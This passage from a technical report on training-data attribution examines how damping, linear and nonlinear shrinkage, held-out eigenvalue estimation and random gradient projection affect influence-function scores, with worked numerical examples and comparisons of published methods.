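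There is good evidence that tuning λ helps. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured rankings with LDS, using 50 retrained models for each experiment. In one case, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score. LDS often rose to a single peak as λ increased and then fell, so too much damping also hurt. They also prove, under technical assumptions that do not always hold strictly, that a closely related correlation improves as λ rises from zero. Some methods are less sensitive to λ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 for small image classifiers and compared predicted group effects with retraining. The rank correlation barely changed for two of its four methods and was somewhat less stable for the others.

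The reply works if retraining is the standard, because the target then stays fixed as λ varies. The best λ will compensate for every mismatch with retraining, including early stopping, and not just for sampling noise. Wang and colleagues define their curvature matrix as an average over the whole training set, so the gains they found need not come from a small fitting sample. If the PBRF is the standard, each λ has its own correct ranking, so a search for the best λ has no fixed target.

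### How noise reweights layers

The factor κ/λ multiplies every score from a single covariance estimate equally, so it cannot change their order. But K-FAC and EK-FAC treat each layer's curvature separately, and the score is a sum over layers, each of which can have its own κ.

In a simple example, researchers directly estimate the curvature matrices of two layers. Both true matrices are the identity and λ is 0.1, but d/N is 0.1 for the first layer and 1 for the second. With unlimited data, both layers would multiply the dot product of the gradients by 1/1.1, or 0.91. With these sample sizes, κ is 0.11 for the first layer and 0.37 for the second, and the average multipliers are 0.99 and 2.7. The second layer counts almost three times as much as the first only because its curvature estimate is noisier.

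This can reverse a ranking. For example, one passage might have dot products with the query of 3 in the first layer and 1 in the second, while another has 1 and 2.

| | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Average with these samples | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Same, after multiplying each layer by its λ/κ | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Multiplying each layer's contribution by λ/κ removes the overall factor and restores the order in this case, but the noisy layer still has the wrong balance between flat and sharp directions whenever its true eigenvalues differ.

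Layers with equal aspect ratios can still have different κ/λ. A λ of 0.1 is heavy damping for a layer whose typical eigenvalue is 0.001 and very light damping for one whose typical eigenvalue is 100. If d is near or above N, κ/λ will be far larger in the second layer.

### Damping Kronecker factors

K-FAC inverts the product A ⊗ S, and there are two common ways to damp it. The more direct one adds λ to the product. Take an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s. Along this output direction, the damped matrix is

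sA + λI = s × (A + (λ/s)I).

For each eigenvalue s of S, the damping on A is λ/s. This damping is light for output directions with large gradients and heavy for those with small gradients. Likewise, for each eigenvalue a of A, the damping on S is λ/a.

Sampling noise in A therefore affects each output direction differently. In the next table, A has the spectrum from the worked example, with d/N = 2 and λ = 0.1, and S is exact.

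| s | Damping on A (λ/s) | Effective damping on A (κ) | Flat relative to sharp, unlimited data | Flat relative to sharp, this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 17 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The overall factor, κ divided by λ/s, also varies. It is about 47 in the first row, 7 in the second and 2 in the third. Noise in A thus gives too much weight to output directions where s is large. These calculations ignore the noise that S also has in practice.

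The other approach is to damp each factor before multiplying. Martens and Grosse replace A with A + π√λ I and S with S + (√λ/π) I, where π is a positive number that splits the damping between them. They did this mainly to save computation. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) explains that adding λI to the product breaks its Kronecker structure, so one can no longer invert the factors separately.

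The two approaches give different curvatures. For a pair of eigenvalues a and s, damping the factors gives

(a + π√λ)(s + √λ/π) = as + λ + √λ(a/π + πs).

Damping the product gives only as + λ. Damping the factors separately adds extra terms, which can be large when a and s are very unequal. Let λ = 0.01 and π = 1. If a and s are both 0.1, the damped product is 0.02 and the product of the damped factors is 0.04. If a is 10 and s is 0.001, the undamped curvature is still 0.01 and the damped product is still 0.02. But the product of the damped factors is about 1.02, so this direction gets about one fiftieth of the weight it would get if we damped the product.

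The extra terms also change the quantity being estimated, because they add two penalties that the PBRF does not have. Let ΔW be a change to the layer's weights. The term with a penalises the average squared size of ΔW a, the change in the layer's outputs. The term with s penalises the average squared size of ΔWᵀδ, the change in the gradient that the layer passes back. The PBRF instead penalises changes in the weights and in the model's final outputs.

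Damping the factors does have one advantage under noise. A gets the same damping in every output direction, so it has a single κ. If the estimates of A and S are independent, the average overall multiplier is the same for every direction in the layer and cannot reorder that layer's scores. Martens and Grosse also found that damping the factors often worked better than exact damping, but their goal was to train networks faster.

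For attribution, the computational reason mostly no longer applies, because once researchers have the eigenvectors of A and S, as EK-FAC requires, they can add λ directly to each product of their eigenvalues or to each re-estimated eigenvalue. The formula for κ doesn't apply to EK-FAC, however. If EK-FAC's second pass uses new text and the true covariances are the identity, the new eigenvalues are all close to correct, so λ acts almost as intended.

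### Flat directions as noise

In *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning*, Granziol and Baskerville (2020) argue that the flattest directions of an estimated curvature matrix are mostly noise. They wanted to explain why optimisers that rescale each step by an estimate of curvature often produce models that do worse on new data than models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They conjecture that light damping lets these optimisers move too far in flat directions, where the estimate is least reliable.

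They model the Hessian of a batch of training data as the true Hessian plus a random matrix. Let P be the number of weights, B the number of examples in the batch, and σ the sampling noise in one entry of the Hessian. Consider an eigenvector of the true Hessian with eigenvalue ν. As P grows, its squared overlap with the matching eigenvector of the batch Hessian tends to

1 − Pσ²/(Bν²) if |ν| > σ√(P/B), and to 0 otherwise.

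In this model, only sharp directions can be distinguished from the noise. Granziol and Baskerville also show that adding a damping of δ is algebraically the same as mixing the estimated Hessian with the identity, with a weight of 1/(1 + δ) on the estimate, and multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 + δ). They conclude that damping is a form of shrinkage and should increase with the noise.

In their experiments, more damping often improved accuracy on held-out images. Adam is an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, and its usual damping is 10⁻⁸. They raised this to 0.005 for VGG-16, an image classifier with over 16 million weights, and to 0.0001 for a larger-scale test with ResNet-50.

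| Model and dataset | SGD | Adam, usual damping | Adam, more damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 61.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.7% | 74.0% (one run) | 76.6% |

VGG-16 showed a similar pattern when trained with K-FAC. At a learning rate of 0.0001, accuracy was 62.2% with a damping of 0.001, 60.2% with 0.0003 and 56.0% with 0.0001. Accuracy on the training data fell much less. Too much damping also hurt some of the Adam runs.

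A simpler experiment used logistic regression on 1,000 handwritten digits. This problem has a single minimum, so bad local minima can't explain the results. Lower damping again raised test error. Shrinking the steps in the sharp directions by a factor of 3 or 10 also raised test error more than training error.

All of these tests concern optimisation, and their conclusion may not carry over to influence scores. An optimiser multiplies its estimated curvature by a noisy batch gradient, so damping may help by suppressing noise in the gradient. An influence score uses the exact gradients of one query and one training example, so only the curvature is noisy. The amount of data also differs greatly. For VGG-16 with batches of 128 examples, P/B is at least 125,000, whereas the plausible ratios for A and S in an earlier section were mostly below 1.

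The theorem also assumes that the true Hessian is exactly zero outside a fixed number of directions, so the remaining directions contain only noise. Measured activation spectra look more like power laws, with many small but nonzero eigenvalues. The theorem further assumes that the noise is the same size in every direction. But in a sample covariance of Gaussian data, the noise along a direction chosen in advance is proportional to the true variance there, so the relative error is no larger in flat directions than in sharp ones.

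### Flat directions and rare examples

A direction can also be flat because few examples use it. Curvature is an average over the data, so a direction that matters a lot for one sequence in 10,000 will look almost flat. That direction could still be the main link between a query about an obscure subject and the few training passages on it, and heavy damping would then hide the connection.

*Steering by Influence* makes a related argument that the inverse curvature favours training examples specific to a concept over those that affect the model broadly. It does so by lowering the weight of directions in which small changes would strongly alter the model's predictions across the reference data. Applying this reasoning to rare examples is a further step, which this report supports with arithmetic rather than an experiment.

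Suppose the gradient has a component of 1 along a rare direction in one sequence out of 10,000, and zero in the rest. The true curvature along that direction is then 0.0001. Along a common direction, every sequence has a component of 1 or −1, so the curvature is 1. The gradients of a query and a training passage each have a component of 1 along both directions.

| λ | Contribution of the rare direction | Contribution of the common direction |
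|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |

Raising λ reduces the rare direction's contribution by a factor of 500 and barely affects the common direction's. The rare direction still counts eleven times as much as the common one, because damping limits the weight of a flat direction without removing it.

The low damping that favours rare directions also makes the score depend on a curvature that is hard to estimate. A fitting sample of 5,000 sequences will probably contain no example of the rare direction. The direction's estimated curvature is then zero, and with λ = 0.0001 its contribution is 10,000. If the sample contains one example, the estimated curvature is 0.0002 and the contribution is about 3,300. With λ = 0.1, the contribution is about 10 in both cases.

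## Shrinkage and how to set its strength

Damping adds the same amount, λ, to every eigenvalue of an estimated covariance matrix. Statisticians more often use shrinkage, which averages the sample covariance with a simpler matrix. When the simpler matrix is a multiple of the identity, the two methods rank training examples in the same order, so a method for choosing the amount of shrinkage can also be used to choose λ.

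### Damping as linear shrinkage

Let μ be the mean eigenvalue of the sample covariance Σ̂, and let ρ be a weight between 0 and 1. Linear shrinkage replaces Σ̂ with

(1 − ρ)Σ̂ + ρμI.

Every eigenvalue moves a fraction ρ of the way toward the mean. If μ is 1 and ρ is 0.2, eigenvalues of 3 and 0.1 become 2.6 and 0.28. Taking out a factor of 1 − ρ gives

(1 − ρ)Σ̂ + ρμI = (1 − ρ)(Σ̂ + λI), where λ = ρμ/(1 − ρ).

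Shrinkage with strength ρ = λ/(λ + μ) gives the same matrix as damping with strength λ, up to a constant factor, so the ranking stays the same.

A common rule for EK-FAC sets each layer's λ to 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue, so ρ is always 0.1/1.1, or 1/11. Because λ scales with the layer's eigenvalues, the rule avoids damping one layer heavily and another hardly at all just because their gradients differ in size. But it doesn't account for width or sample size. A layer of width 1,000 with a billion fitting tokens gets the same ρ as a layer of width 16,000 with 20,000 tokens. The rule also makes the penalty in the PBRF stronger in layers with high average curvature.

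*Fast Deep Hedging with Second-Order Optimization* (2024) derives a similar scheme from shrinkage, for training networks with EK-FAC. Each layer's eigenvalues shrink toward their mean, and the user tunes a single ρ for all layers. The constant 1/(1 − ρ) is then the same in every layer and still cannot affect the ranking. If each layer has its own ρ, the constant can change the ranking. As a layer's ρ approaches 1, its λ goes to infinity and its damped contribution vanishes, but its shrunk contribution approaches the plain dot product divided by μ.

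Granziol and Baskerville used this algebra to explain damping in optimisers, but they warn that it does not by itself establish a meaningful link between damping and shrinkage estimators. For influence scores, the algebra shows that rankings carry over between the two methods, but not that the ρ that gives the best covariance estimate also gives the best scores.

### The Ledoit–Wolf weight

The best-known formula for ρ comes from a 2004 paper by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf. Thornton (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation*, uses it as the reference baseline. Ledoit and Wolf chose ρ to minimise the average of

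‖(1 − ρ)Σ̂ + ρμI − Σ‖²,

where Σ is the true covariance and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Let b² be the average of ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖², the sampling error. Let a² be ‖Σ − μI‖², which measures how much the true eigenvalues differ from one another. Since the sample covariance is correct on average, the loss equals

(1 − ρ)²b² + ρ²a²,

if we treat μ as known. The minimum is at

ρ = b²/(a² + b²), or equivalently λ = μb²/a².

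So the formula shrinks more when the sample is noisy and less when the true eigenvalues are very unequal.

The data provide estimates of both parts. The sum a² + b² is the average of ‖Σ̂ − μI‖², which we can compute directly from the sample. For b², the usual estimate with N independent vectors is

(1/N²) Σₙ ‖xₙxₙᵀ − Σ̂‖².

Tokens in the same document are not independent, so for text it makes more sense to average xxᵀ within each sequence first. With n sequences of equal length and averages Mₛ, the estimate of b² becomes (1/n²) Σₛ ‖Mₛ − Σ̂‖². If this exceeds the estimate of a² + b², ρ is set to 1.

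For independent Gaussian samples, b² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues plus the square of their sum, all divided by N. Let P be the participation ratio from the section on sample covariances. If P is much smaller than d, then

ρ ≈ (P + 1)/(N + P + 1).

The dimension no longer appears in the formula for this weight. The next table compares the weight for two spectra used earlier. One has half its eigenvalues at 1.9 and half at 0.1. The other is a power law with exponent 1.2 and width 3,072, for which P is about 15.

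| d/N | ρ for the two-level spectrum | ρ for the power law | ρ from the 0.1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.00005 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0005 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.003 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.091 |

The power-law weights are tiny, even with half as many samples as dimensions. The Ledoit–Wolf weight for such a spectrum reaches 1/11 only when N falls to 10(P + 1), or about 160. For the participation ratios of 10 to 80 that Jha and Reagen measured in typical layers, that N ranges from 110 to 810. Published fitting samples are usually far larger, so the 0.1 rule shrinks too much by the Ledoit–Wolf standard.

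### Why the best covariance may give poor scores

Squared error in a curvature estimate is a poor measure of how accurate its inverse is. Suppose the estimate gives 9.9 for an eigenvalue of 10 and 0.01 for an eigenvalue of 0.1. The squared errors are similar, at 0.01 and 0.008. But the first error changes that direction's weight in the inverse by 1%, while the second makes the weight ten times too large. When a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, minimising squared error mostly means estimating those few accurately.

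In the power-law example with d/N = 0.5, the Ledoit–Wolf λ is only about 6% of the smallest true eigenvalue, so the inverse is almost undamped and keeps most of its noise. We can calculate the effect on scores with the formulas for damped inverses from the previous section. If the query and training gradients both have covariance Σ, and the ideal scores use the true covariance with no damping, the finite-sample scores have these correlations with the ideal ones.

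| d/N | Ledoit–Wolf | 0.1 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | Above 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the smaller sample, the 0.1 rule does better than Ledoit–Wolf and happens to come within about 0.01 of the best result achievable with any λ. With a hundred times as much data, the 0.1 rule damps too much and Ledoit–Wolf does better. Neither method is reliable at both sample sizes. The comparison would also change if the ideal scores included some damping, as they do when the PBRF is the standard.

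Another way to choose the weight is to minimize a loss that involves the inverse, such as the negative log-likelihood of new data under a Gaussian model with the shrunk covariance. In the example above, the error in the large eigenvalue adds about 0.00003 nats per sample to this loss, and the error in the small one adds about 3.3 nats. Thornton compares a weight chosen by squared error with one chosen by held-out likelihood and finds that each is better under different conditions.

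The choice of comparison data matters for either loss. Chalvidal and colleagues explain that comparing a shrunk covariance with the sample it came from makes the error look too small. They recommend correcting for this or comparing with held-out data, and report that a modest held-out set gave stable estimates in their experiments. They also show that the combination of Σ̂ and the identity with the lowest squared error generally has weights that do not add up to 1. For a single covariance, allowing such weights does not improve ranking, because only the ratio of the two weights affects the order.

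Another reason not to rely on the Ledoit–Wolf weight alone is that it accounts only for sampling noise, so it goes to zero as N grows. K-FAC also has errors that more data cannot remove. Martens and Grosse suggest that λ had to stay large in their training experiments to compensate for K-FAC's inaccuracy, with the side effect of "washing out" small eigenvalues that represent important low-curvature directions. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* similarly suggests raising the damping to limit the impact of directions that K-FAC wrongly estimates to have low curvature. Both papers are about optimisation, but the same structural errors affect influence scores.

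### A comparison in a harmful-prompt detector

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares covariance corrections on language-model activations, although it does not test attribution. The paper builds a detector for harmful prompts. At each layer, the detector takes the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe prompts and multiplies it by the inverse covariance of activations within each class. This is the same algebra as multiplying a query gradient by an inverse curvature matrix. The detector then classifies a prompt by how its activations line up with the resulting directions across layers.

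The next table gives the detector's F1 score, a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms, out of 100.

| Covariance correction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | With 100 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | Not reported |
| Inverse without shrinkage | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Variances only, no covariances | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed damping, λ = 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
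| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

The unregularised inverse was far worse than no correction, and the best correction improved on a simple difference of averages by less than one point. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage when data are scarce, but in their table fixed damping is ahead by 2.1 points with 100 samples. With the full data, Ledoit–Wolf was ahead by 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than the half-point difference they treat as statistically significant.

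Ledoit–Wolf also did worse with little data in the power-law calculation, but the similarity could be a coincidence. The detector needs only one good direction per layer, whereas an influence study has to rank millions of examples, so the best damping may differ between the two tasks.

### Nonlinear shrinkage

Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue by the same fraction of its distance from the mean. Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample eigenvectors too, but can correct each eigenvalue by a different amount. For a sample eigenvector v̂, the ideal replacement eigenvalue in squared error is

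v̂ᵀΣv̂,

the true variance along that direction. It is usually different from every true eigenvalue, because v̂ is tilted away from the true eigenvectors.

In the spiked model, v has a true eigenvalue of ℓ and every other direction has an eigenvalue of 1. If q = (v̂·v)² is the overlap between the estimated direction v̂ and v, the variance along v̂ is ℓq + 1 − q. The two cases below use d/N = 0.5.

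| True eigenvalue ℓ | Sample eigenvalue | Overlap | True variance along the estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 0.86 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The right correction lowers the sharp direction's sample eigenvalue from 5.6 to 4.4, which is below the true value, and raises the flat direction's sevenfold. It sets all the remaining sample eigenvalues, which lie between 0.09 and 2.91, to 1. Linear shrinkage can't do this because a single straight-line formula would have to flatten the middle of the spectrum while leaving the extremes mostly in place.

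The true covariance is unknown in practice, but Baskerville explains that in the limit of large matrices, one can replace the terms that depend on it with quantities computed from the sample spectrum. For comparison, Thornton uses a method that applies a formula to each sample eigenvalue, based on an estimate of the spectrum's density and Marchenko–Pastur theory. Such formulas usually assume independent samples, so tokens from the same document would again cause problems.

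The ideal eigenvalue also depends on the loss. For the flat direction in the table, which has a sample eigenvalue of 0.075, three reasonable losses give three different ideal eigenvalues.

| Quantity with the smallest squared error | Replacement eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| The covariance | 0.53 |
| The inverse covariance | 0.30 |
| Scores between gradients with covariance Σ | About 0.75 |

The last value is the highest because a typical gradient has only a small component along a flat direction, so giving that direction too much weight adds more noise than signal. A researcher whose query has a large component along that direction might prefer a lower value, so the best corrected spectrum depends on the query.

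Nonlinear shrinkage does not always improve on simpler methods. Thornton combined it with averaging the covariance over known symmetries in the data. The combination helped slightly with stock returns under some conditions, but did substantial harm on small samples of image patches.

Nonlinear shrinkage also cannot correct the eigenvectors. Chalvidal and colleagues propose a neural estimator that can change them. On brain scans with twice as many dimensions as samples, it predicted held-out data better than Ledoit–Wolf. It is unclear whether the estimator would be practical for thousands of wide layers.

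### Held-out eigenvalues

EK-FAC's second pass resembles nonlinear shrinkage because it keeps the eigenvectors and replaces the eigenvalues. As noted in the section on sample covariances, the second pass corrects sampling error only if it uses new text. The argument for this, given below, is mathematical rather than experimental.

Start with a full covariance matrix. Suppose v̂ is an eigenvector of Σ̂, and we measure the variance along it with the same N samples. The answer is

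(1/N) Σₙ (v̂·xₙ)² = v̂ᵀΣ̂v̂,

which is the sample eigenvalue again. Wang and colleagues prove the same identity for gradients and the empirical Fisher, as a step in a proof about damping. The second pass has corrected nothing.

The variance along v̂ can also be measured with new samples, whose covariance is Σ̂′. Because these samples were not used to choose v̂, the average of v̂ᵀΣ̂′v̂ for a fixed v̂ is exactly v̂ᵀΣv̂, the value that nonlinear shrinkage tries to calculate. In the table of spiked directions, reusing the data would give 5.6 and 0.075, while new data would give about 4.4 and 0.53.

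Using the same sample to find the eigenvectors and to measure the variance along them biases the estimates. The top eigenvector is the direction in which the sample varies most, so its measured variance is partly luck and is too large. Predicting next year's returns from those of last year's best fund manager has the same problem. At the bottom of the spectrum, where directions are chosen for low variance, the measured variance is too small.

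The unbiasedness argument also applies to EK-FAC. Once a pair of eigenvectors has been computed from A and S, the average squared gradient component along that pair over new sequences is an unbiased estimate of the true variance. If the average is taken over the same text used to compute A and S, the estimate is biased, but it need not equal a sample eigenvalue, because EK-FAC uses whole-sequence gradients and takes its eigenvectors from A and S separately.

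The size of the bias depends on the aspect ratios of A and S. In the earlier feed-forward example, with 5,000 sequences and a token correlation of 0.1, d/N for S was 0.33. If activations and gradients were independent, the eigenvalues inherited from S could range from about 0.18 to 2.5 times their correct values. With thousands of independent samples per dimension, as in the main grammar study by Dai and colleagues, the bias would be negligible.

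If text is plentiful, using new text in the second pass takes almost no extra work. EK-FAC computes gradients in both passes anyway, so a researcher can run the second pass on different documents. The two sets should not share near-copies. Each new variance still has random error, which can be large for directions that few sequences use, but the estimates are no longer consistently too high or too low at either end of the spectrum.

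When text is limited, splitting it makes the eigenvectors less accurate. If halving the sample raises d/N from 0.1 to 0.2, the overlap for a direction with twice the background variance falls from 0.82 to 0.67. One compromise is to estimate the eigenvectors from most of the documents and the variances from a smaller set.

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) used a partly held-out design in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, which studies image generators that learn to remove random noise from pictures. In some experiments, they drew 250 random noise samples for each training image, using 125 to find the eigenvectors and the other 125 to measure the variances. They did this to match K-FAC's running time. Both halves used the same images, so the variance measurements were independent of the random noise used to find the eigenvectors but not of the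 choice of images.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether re-estimating the eigenvalues helps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining better than K-FAC in every configuration they compared. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement in attribution and used plain K-FAC. They worked with compressed gradients and millions of sentences, so reused text is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. Neither comparison isolates the effect of held-out data.

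### Choosing λ by retraining

With enough computing power, researchers can avoid the theory by trying many values of λ and keeping the one that best predicts the results of retraining. Wang and colleagues did this in a large study.

The experiments covered plain influence functions with three ways of inverting the Hessian: directly, with conjugate gradients, and with LiSSA, a random iterative method. They also included TRAK and LoGra, which compress gradients before inverting their covariance, and TracIn, which uses no curvature. The models were a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), a ResNet-9 classifier for a two-class image dataset (CIFAR-2), and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). Each experiment varied one or two settings and held the others fixed.

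The threefold gain in LDS mentioned in the previous section came from the conjugate-gradient version, which solves for the inverse step by step and took only ten steps by default. Small values of λ make the problem harder to solve in a fixed number of steps, so some of the gain could come from a more accurate solution rather than from less noise in the curvature.

TRAK and LoGra, which compress gradients, became more sensitive to λ as the projection size (the number of dimensions left after compression) increased. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly at low λ, but the larger projection gave better LDS when λ was well chosen. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger projection brings the curvature matrix closer to singular, as one would expect when d grows and the number of training examples stays the same.

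This also explains why larger projections sometimes lowered LDS in the original work on TRAK, even though they preserve more information. TRAK uses no damping by default, so an experiment that varies the projection size with λ fixed at zero mixes the benefit of keeping more information with the harm of a noisier inverse.

The best settings did not carry over between models and datasets. For example, scores from the fifth pass through the training data were best for the digit network but poor for the image classifier.

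### Choosing λ without retraining

Retraining dozens of models is too expensive for a large language model, so Wang and colleagues also propose a rule that needs only the trained model. Let F be the empirical Fisher, and let f be the gradient of the model's output on a query. For k = 1, 2 and 3, define

tₖ = fᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFf.

The rule computes

ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃)

for a set of validation queries, and picks the λ at which the average ξ is closest to 0.5.

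The rule comes from a condition under which raising λ is certain to improve a correlation closely related to LDS. The condition compares ξ with another number between 0 and 1, but computing that number would require retraining. Wang and colleagues use 0.5 instead, because it worked in all their experiments. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, since ξ changes quickly with λ in that range.

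There is a simple way to understand ξ. Write μᵢ for the eigenvalues of F and cᵢ for the components of f along its eigenvectors. Then

tₖ = Σᵢ cᵢ²μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ)ᵏ.

If we give direction i a weight proportional to its term in t₁, a little algebra shows that

ξ = 1/√(1 + V²),

where V is the standard deviation of the damped inverse eigenvalues 1/(μᵢ + λ), divided by their mean. So ξ = 0.5 means V = √3. The rule raises λ until the weights that different directions receive vary by no more than about 1.7 times their average. When λ is very large, all directions have nearly the same weight and ξ is close to 1.

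For the power-law spectrum with unlimited data and queries that resemble the training gradients, ξ reaches 0.5 when λ is about three times the mean eigenvalue, or about 30 times the value from the 0.1 rule. At that λ, ρ is about 0.76. Ledoit–Wolf would apply no shrinkage here. Since setting ξ to 0.5 damps heavily even without sampling noise, the damping must be compensating for something else, such as the difference between influence functions and retraining.

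The team tested the rule in six settings. Two used logistic regression on digits, one with gradients compressed to 512 dimensions and one with uncompressed gradients. Two used a small network on digits, one with 512 dimensions and one with 4,096. The last two used ResNet-9 and a music transformer, both with 4,096 dimensions. In each setting, they applied the rule to TRAK and to influence functions based on the empirical Fisher. The chosen λ generally gave much better LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value.

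They also tried setting λ equal to the eigenvalue at a fixed percentile of the spectrum, from the 10th to the 90th. No percentile worked well in every setting, so other simple rules based on the spectrum may also be unreliable. They did not test setting λ to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue.

### A damping sweep for diffusion models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared how sensitive K-FAC and TRAK are to damping on image generators with 38.3 million parameters. One of their datasets had 5,000 images of cars and horses, and another had 50,000 images from ten classes. For each benchmark on these datasets, they retrained 500 models, using five random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. (Their method labelled "K-FAC" used EK-FAC in the main experiments.)

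For K-FAC, any sufficiently small λ generally worked reasonably well, including the default of 10⁻⁸. TRAK often failed completely when λ was too small, and lost accuracy when λ was not tuned to the problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider this sensitivity a serious limitation, because most users cannot retrain hundreds of models to tune λ.

Sample size is a likely explanation. The TRAK experiments compressed each gradient to 32,768 dimensions. With 5,000 training images, the gradients' covariance has rank at most 5,000, so about 85% of its eigenvalues must be zero. With 50,000 images, d/N is 0.66, which still makes the undamped inverse very noisy. K-FAC estimates much smaller matrices, and each image provides many activation vectors for them, from different image positions and noise samples.

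The sweep doesn't prove this explanation, because the two methods differ in other ways. TRAK used an empirical Fisher and random projections, whereas K-FAC used sampled targets and the original gradients. A direct test would change only the number of images used to fit the covariance and repeat the damping sweep for each number.

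## Projecting gradients before inverting their covariance

Damping and shrinkage change the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix but leave its dimension alone. Projection reduces the dimension. A researcher multiplies every gradient by a matrix P with m rows and d columns, where m is much smaller than d, and then fits and inverts an m-by-m covariance. If F is the fitted curvature matrix, the score becomes

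(Pq)ᵀ (PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pg).

P is usually random, and is then also called a sketch, with m as the sketch size. Projection is used mainly to save storage and computation, because the shorter gradients can be stored once and reused for every later query. It also lowers the ratio of dimension to sample size, which affects estimation noise.

### How TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar compress gradients

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced LDS, treats a neural network as a kind of logistic regression. Logistic regression has a standard formula for the effect of deleting one example, which inverts a weighted covariance of the input vectors. TRAK approximates the network by a model that is linear in its parameters, so gradients of the network's output replace the input vectors. These gradients are too long to use directly, so TRAK first shortens them by multiplying them by a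 random matrix.

The random matrix can be too large. For the feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, compressing the gradient's 67 million entries to 4,096 takes a matrix with 275 billion entries. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) avoid this with LoGra, a method introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*. LoGra uses one small matrix to shorten each token's activations, for example from 4,096 numbers to 64, and another to shorten its output gradient from 16,384 to 64. It then takes the outer product of the two short vectors and sums over tokens, which gives a 64-by-64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers. This is equivalent to projecting the full gradient with P = P_A ⊗ P_S, but LoGra never needs to compute the full gradient, and the two small matrices have only 1.3 million entries in total. According to *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), LoGra's default is 64 per side.

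TrackStar also projects both sides of each layer's gradient. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used it to search 365 million passages for the sources of facts known to a model with 8 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that TrackStar's curvature matrix combines the compressed gradients of training examples and queries. TrackStar then rescales the corrected gradients to unit length so that a few very long ones can't dominate the ranking.

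### Why preserving distances is not enough

An influence score depends on the inverse of a matrix, and random projection changes that matrix. Papers on these methods often justify the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, but the lemma guarantees only that a sketch whose size grows as log(n)/ε² preserves all the distances between n vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε.

Suppose F has rank 5,000, with 20 sharp directions of eigenvalue 1, 180 intermediate ones of eigenvalue 0.01 and 4,800 flat ones of eigenvalue 0.0001. A random sketch of size 500 preserves squared lengths with a typical error of about 6%. Without damping, the inverse should give each flat direction a weight of 10,000, but after sketching the average weight is about 670. The sketch maps 5,000 directions into 500 dimensions, so each flat direction overlaps with many others and picks up some of their curvature. The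 sharp directions keep almost exactly the right weight.

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works out how large a sketch must be to preserve scores instead of distances. Most of its theorems concern gradients in the span of F, meaning combinations of F's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues.

### Without damping, the sketch must be as large as the rank

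The first theorem says that a sketch preserves every undamped score in the span exactly if, and only if, it sends no nonzero vector in the span to zero. This requires m to be at least the rank r of F. (For a singular F, the inverse here is the pseudo-inverse.)

Suppose the sketch sends some nonzero gradient g in the span to zero. The sketched score of g with itself is then zero, but its true self-influence is positive, so no relative error bound, such as "within 10%", can hold for all gradients. If the sketch is one-to-one on the span, the distortion in the gradients cancels the distortion in the inverse.

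In a large network, the rank of the gradient covariance is usually close to the number of fitting examples. An exact sketch therefore needs about as many dimensions as there are examples, whether that is 5,000 or a million.

### With damping, the effective dimension matters instead

Let D(λ) be the effective dimension of F at damping λ. Hu and colleagues prove that if

m ≥ C × (D(λ) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

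for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of gradients in the span satisfies

|sketched score − unsketched score| ≤ ε √(qᵀF⁻¹q × gᵀF⁻¹g).

The proof first writes each gradient as F^(1/2) times another vector. The sketched score then depends on the matrix F^(1/2)PᵀPF^(1/2), which is the sample covariance of m random vectors whose true covariance is F, so the sketch size m acts as a sample size. A concentration theorem like Koltchinskii and Lounici's shows that, after adding λI, this matrix is within a factor of 1 ± ε/2 of F + λI in every direction. Flat directions need no separate argument because λ dominates both matrices there.
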